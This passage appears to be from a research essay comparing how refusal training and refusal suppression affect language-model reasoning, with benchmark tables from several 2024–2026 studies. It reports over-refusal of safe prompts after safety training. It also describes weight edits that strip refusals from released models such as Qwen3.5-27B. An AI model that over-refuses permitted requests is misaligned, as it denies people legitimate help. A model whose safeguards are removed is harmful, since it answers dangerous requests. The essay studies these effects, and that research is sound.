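Outsiders can't settle such disagreements because the maintainer keeps the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. This is a sensible precaution for a ranking that model makers want to top, but it prevents anyone else from checking whether the expected answers are right, or whether a reply lost marks for being a refusal, a mistake or a correct answer in an unexpected form.

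The maintainer could fix part of this without revealing any questions by listing how many each model refused and how many it got wrong. Readers could then calculate bounds on each model's knowledge and see which official models had really done worse than an uncensored fine-tune and which had declined to answer.

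## One model measured before and after its refusals change

Comparing the same model before and after its refusals change helps show whether refusals make it less capable. This is a more direct test than comparing separately trained assistants, such as Hermes and Meta's models, because both versions share all their earlier training. Researchers have found that adding refusals can badly damage a model's reasoning, which is the strongest support for the idea that refusals reduce ability. Suppressing refusals afterwards has mostly left scores about the same or lowered them.

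### The Safety Tax experiments

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave refusal training to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model. Each model's developers had started with the same Qwen assistant and trained it to reason at length, which also made it more willing to answer harmful requests.

The researchers trained each model on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, going through the data five times and updating all the weights. They did this separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, several paragraphs of reasoning about the request come before the refusal.

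These are the results for s1.1. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, according to a moderation model.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
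| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points. After ten minutes of training on eight GPUs, the model was worse than the assistant it came from. The number of correct answers on MATH-500 fell from 458 to 244, a drop too large for chance to explain. The other two models each lost about 15 points on GPQA.

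This is better evidence than the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues measured, because this training was meant to teach refusals. It also contradicts SafeChain's earlier report that its data could improve reasoning on some tests.

Official models don't necessarily show a loss of this size. Huang and colleagues used only safety examples in the final stage of training, with no maths or science mixed in to preserve those skills. By contrast, DeepSeek says R1's final stage made it more helpful and harmless while continuing to refine its reasoning. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, and they caution that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

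### Why short refusals cost more

A likely reason DirectRefusal harms reasoning more is that it teaches the model to stop thinking after one sentence, which is enough for a refusal but far too little for a contest maths problem. SafeChain's examples preserve the habit of reasoning at length. They also improved safety less, so part of their smaller harm to reasoning may reflect a smaller change in behaviour.

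The accuracy scores don't show how many maths problems the models refused, but refusals can't be the whole explanation, because some losses occurred without them. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1 for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, beginning with the same letter. The original model answered correctly. The SafeChain version didn't refuse, but after a shorter chain of reasoning it wrongly answered that no such word existed. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, even though its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

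A replication separates refusing from reasoning more clearly. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7B version of s1.1 on three safety datasets. The two teams share a researcher, so the replication isn't fully independent. The reasoning column below averages four tests, and the last column gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model didn't refuse.

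| Training data | Reasoning | Safe prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| STAR-1, with reasoning based on written policies | 40.7 | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT, with a three-step assessment of the request | 21.1 | 81.2% |

Refusing more does not in itself seem to make a model reason worse. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 caused almost the same amount of over-refusal, but their reasoning scores differed by 22 points. R1-ACT caused much less over-refusal than DirectRefusal but reduced reasoning nearly as much. Its examples include some reasoning, which wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

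Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between the safety examples and the model's own way of writing. Other models wrote the examples, so training on them pulls the model away from the style in which it reasons well. To test this, the researchers had s1.1 rewrite DirectRefusal's examples in its own words before training it on them. Accuracy was 29.0% when none of the 600 examples were rewritten and 66.4% when all of them were. The rewritten examples still taught the model to refuse, so the number of refusals in the data can't explain the difference.

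Rewriting the examples prevented only part of the drop in scores. With the full dataset, the 7B model averaged 48.7, about 9 points below its original score. The 32B model dropped from 68.4 to 47.0 with ordinary examples and to 60.1 with rewritten ones.

### Teaching refusals without the loss

Changing less of the model may help more than changing the examples. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data but froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them, a method called LoRA. For a layer with weights $W$, the new weights are

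$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their width and $\alpha$ scales the addition. In a layer with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training can adjust 25 million weights independently. With $r = 1$, LoRA trains only 10,000 numbers.

On DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did, while their reasoning stayed close to the original, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others. This is strong evidence that learning DirectRefusal's refusals doesn't inevitably make a model worse at maths. But LoRA worked poorly on a small assistant without reasoning training, so the result may not apply to the ordinary chat models of 2023.

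*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, a method that trains a model on replies it writes during training instead of on fixed examples. A frozen copy of the model, given extra safety instructions, supplies the target for each next word. Their predictions differ mostly in the first few words, where a reply turns into an answer or a refusal, so training has the most effect there.

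| Model | Reasoning before | After SafeChain | After OPSA | Harmful answers, before and after OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 48.0 | 65.9% → 15.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 49.2% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 27.3% → 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 73.3% → 32.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 54.8% → 8.8% |

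OPSA lowered the reasoning average by 0.4 points across the five models, compared with 4.5 for SafeChain, though the smallest model lost nearly 4 points. Qwen3 8B's gain came entirely from two coding tests, while its average on the maths and science tests fell by about a point. SafeChain training made this model more harmful but raised its score on one of those coding tests almost as much, so the gain is probably unrelated to refusals.

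The newest method also comes close to removing the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mix safety training with maths and coding problems, and adjust the safety updates when they conflict with what those problems require. If $g_s$ is the gradient for safety (the direction in which training would change the weights) and $g_r$ is the gradient for reasoning, the adjusted safety gradient is

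$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose a model had two weights, with a safety gradient of (−3, 4) and a reasoning gradient of (1, 0). The gradients conflict on the first weight, so the formula changes the safety gradient to (0, 4), keeping only the part that doesn't interfere with reasoning.

The average score on general tests changed from 45.9 to 47.4 for a 1.5B model, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7B and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14B. The full 671B DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU. But the extra maths and coding training may have masked some of the loss caused by the safety training. Over-refusal also rose from 4.7% to 22.3% in one comparison, so a model can become less useful even if it keeps its ability.

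Training a computer-operating AI agent to refuse harmful tasks may still have made it slightly worse at ordinary ones. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a Qwen3.5 9B agent with and without examples of such refusals. With the examples, it completed 49.7% of ordinary tasks and avoided 66.3% of attacks, compared with 53.2% and 13.0% without them. The difference in ordinary tasks is about 13 out of roughly 360, which could be chance. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the refusal-trained agent's completion rate to 54.2%, with attack avoidance at 64.3%.

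### Suppressing refusals in Qwen3.5-27B

A 2026 test ran the opposite experiment, starting with a model that refuses. It compared Alibaba's official Qwen3.5-27B with a copy whose publisher had edited the weights to suppress refusals. Users had downloaded the copy about 216,000 times.

| Test | Original | Edited copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.44% | 83.78% | −0.66 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 40.27% | 34.52% | −5.75 |
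| TruthfulQA MC2 | 58.25% | 51.39% | −6.86 |

MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer the highest probability. MC2, which the Open LLM Leaderboard used, is the share of probability the model gives to all the true answers combined. All three scores used log-likelihood scoring, so neither version of the model could lose points by refusing. The results therefore reflect changes in the probabilities the model gives to the answers, and they do not support the idea that refusals were suppressing its knowledge.

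The MMLU loss is about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, but the two versions give mostly the same answers. If 5% of the questions changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be 0.2 points, and the loss would probably be real, though too small for most users to notice. Scores fell in science, social science and the humanities, and rose by about half a point in the remaining subjects.

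The drop on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss as noise. On MC1 it is 47 of 817 questions, or about 2.4 standard errors even when the scores are treated as independent. The MMLU score barely changed, so a general loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause.

The edit may have made the model more agreeable. One TruthfulQA question asks whether juice fasts can detoxify the body, and the correct answer is that no scientific evidence shows this. This answer contradicts what the question suggests, which is somewhat like declining a request. An edit that makes a model less likely to decline might therefore also make it less likely to contradict a popular belief. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing results on questions whose correct answer denies a claim with results on questions whose correct answer affirms one.

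The damage may also come from careless editing. The publisher calls the copy a crude proof of concept, and a better edit of the same model might have harmed it less. But earlier models edited in a similar way also did worse on TruthfulQA, so this copy's crudeness probably doesn't explain all of the damage.

### Other models and harder tests

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives results for six more models and includes a control that the Qwen3.5 test lacked. For each model, the researchers made one copy with its refusals suppressed and, as a control, another with a random edit of the same kind. They tested the original and both copies on 1,000 MMLU questions.

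| Model | Original score (%) | Change with refusals suppressed | Change with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Suppressing refusals raised four scores and lowered two, with an average change of −0.1 points. The random edits changed scores by +0.1 on average. Qwen3 8B's gain of 0.7 is weak evidence that suppressing refusals helped, because a random edit raised the same model's score by 0.3. The models had to write their answers, so a refusal would have lost a mark. Evidently these models hardly ever refused MMLU questions even before the edit.

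The loss is clearer on questions that need long reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers suppressed refusals in four reasoning models and tested them on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and a set of very hard reasoning tasks. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%. The researchers suggest that the parts of the model involved in refusing overlap with those it uses for other tasks.

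Slight damage from an edit could matter much more on such tests than on MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 61% of the problems, but at 98.5% it solves only about 47%.

### Why removal doesn't reverse the loss

The two kinds of experiment measure different changes. If $A_0$ is a model's ability before refusal training, $A_1$ its ability afterwards and $A_2$ its ability once someone has suppressed the refusals, then

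$$A_2 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1)$$

Huang and colleagues found that the effect of refusal training, the first term on the right, could be very negative. The effect of uncensoring an official model, the second term, has mostly been close to zero or negative, which doesn't support the claim that uncensoring makes a model smarter. Both findings can be true, because refusal training may change how a model reasons as well as when it refuses. Suppressing the refusals would then leave the damage to its reasoning in place and might cause more.

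s1.1 scored 63.4 before DirectRefusal and 32.5 after it. Suppressing the model's refusals might recover marks on any maths problems it had declined to attempt, but wouldn't necessarily restore its ability to think through the rest. Repeating the tests with refusals suppressed could check this.

The Safety Tax results therefore support Hartford's early method, which kept refusals out of the training data, more than they support later methods that start from a finished assistant. Support for the early method is still limited, because DirectRefusal contains only refusals, while community developers mostly trained on ordinary instructions with some refusals among them.

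### What a decisive test would hold fixed

AllenAI ran an experiment close to the one needed here while developing its assistant Tulu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes training the 8B version of Llama 3.1 once on the full instruction dataset and once without the safety data. Removing that data lowered the model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and its average on the other 11 tests from 57.1 to 56.5. Its maths score improved slightly, while its scores on coding, instruction following and TruthfulQA got slightly worse.

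This shows no general gain from leaving refusals out, but the second dataset was also smaller and each result comes from one training run. Changing only the random seed moved the 8B model's overall average by up to 0.3 points, and the 70B model's by up to 2.6. Comparing just two 70B models could therefore show a convincing gain or loss unrelated to refusals.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) fine-tuned base models on the same amount of data, 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the safety replies. Some versions learned a stock refusal followed by an explanation of the danger, while others learned only the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained without the stock refusal, up from 39% with it, and its average on six ability tests hardly changed, from 54.1 to 53.3. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from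 49% to 75% and the average from 47.1 to 47.7. Over-refusal can evidently change a lot while ability stays about the same. But every version learned to turn down harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without any refusal training.

A decisive test would train two copies of one model on the same ordinary instructions. One copy would also train on refusals to a set of requests, and the other on compliant answers to the same requests, similar in length and style. Researchers would give both copies the same number of updates and the same share of trainable weights, and repeat the training with several random seeds. They would then suppress refusals in the copy trained to refuse, make a random edit as a control, and test every version on short questions and long reasoning problems, counting refusals separately from wrong answers.
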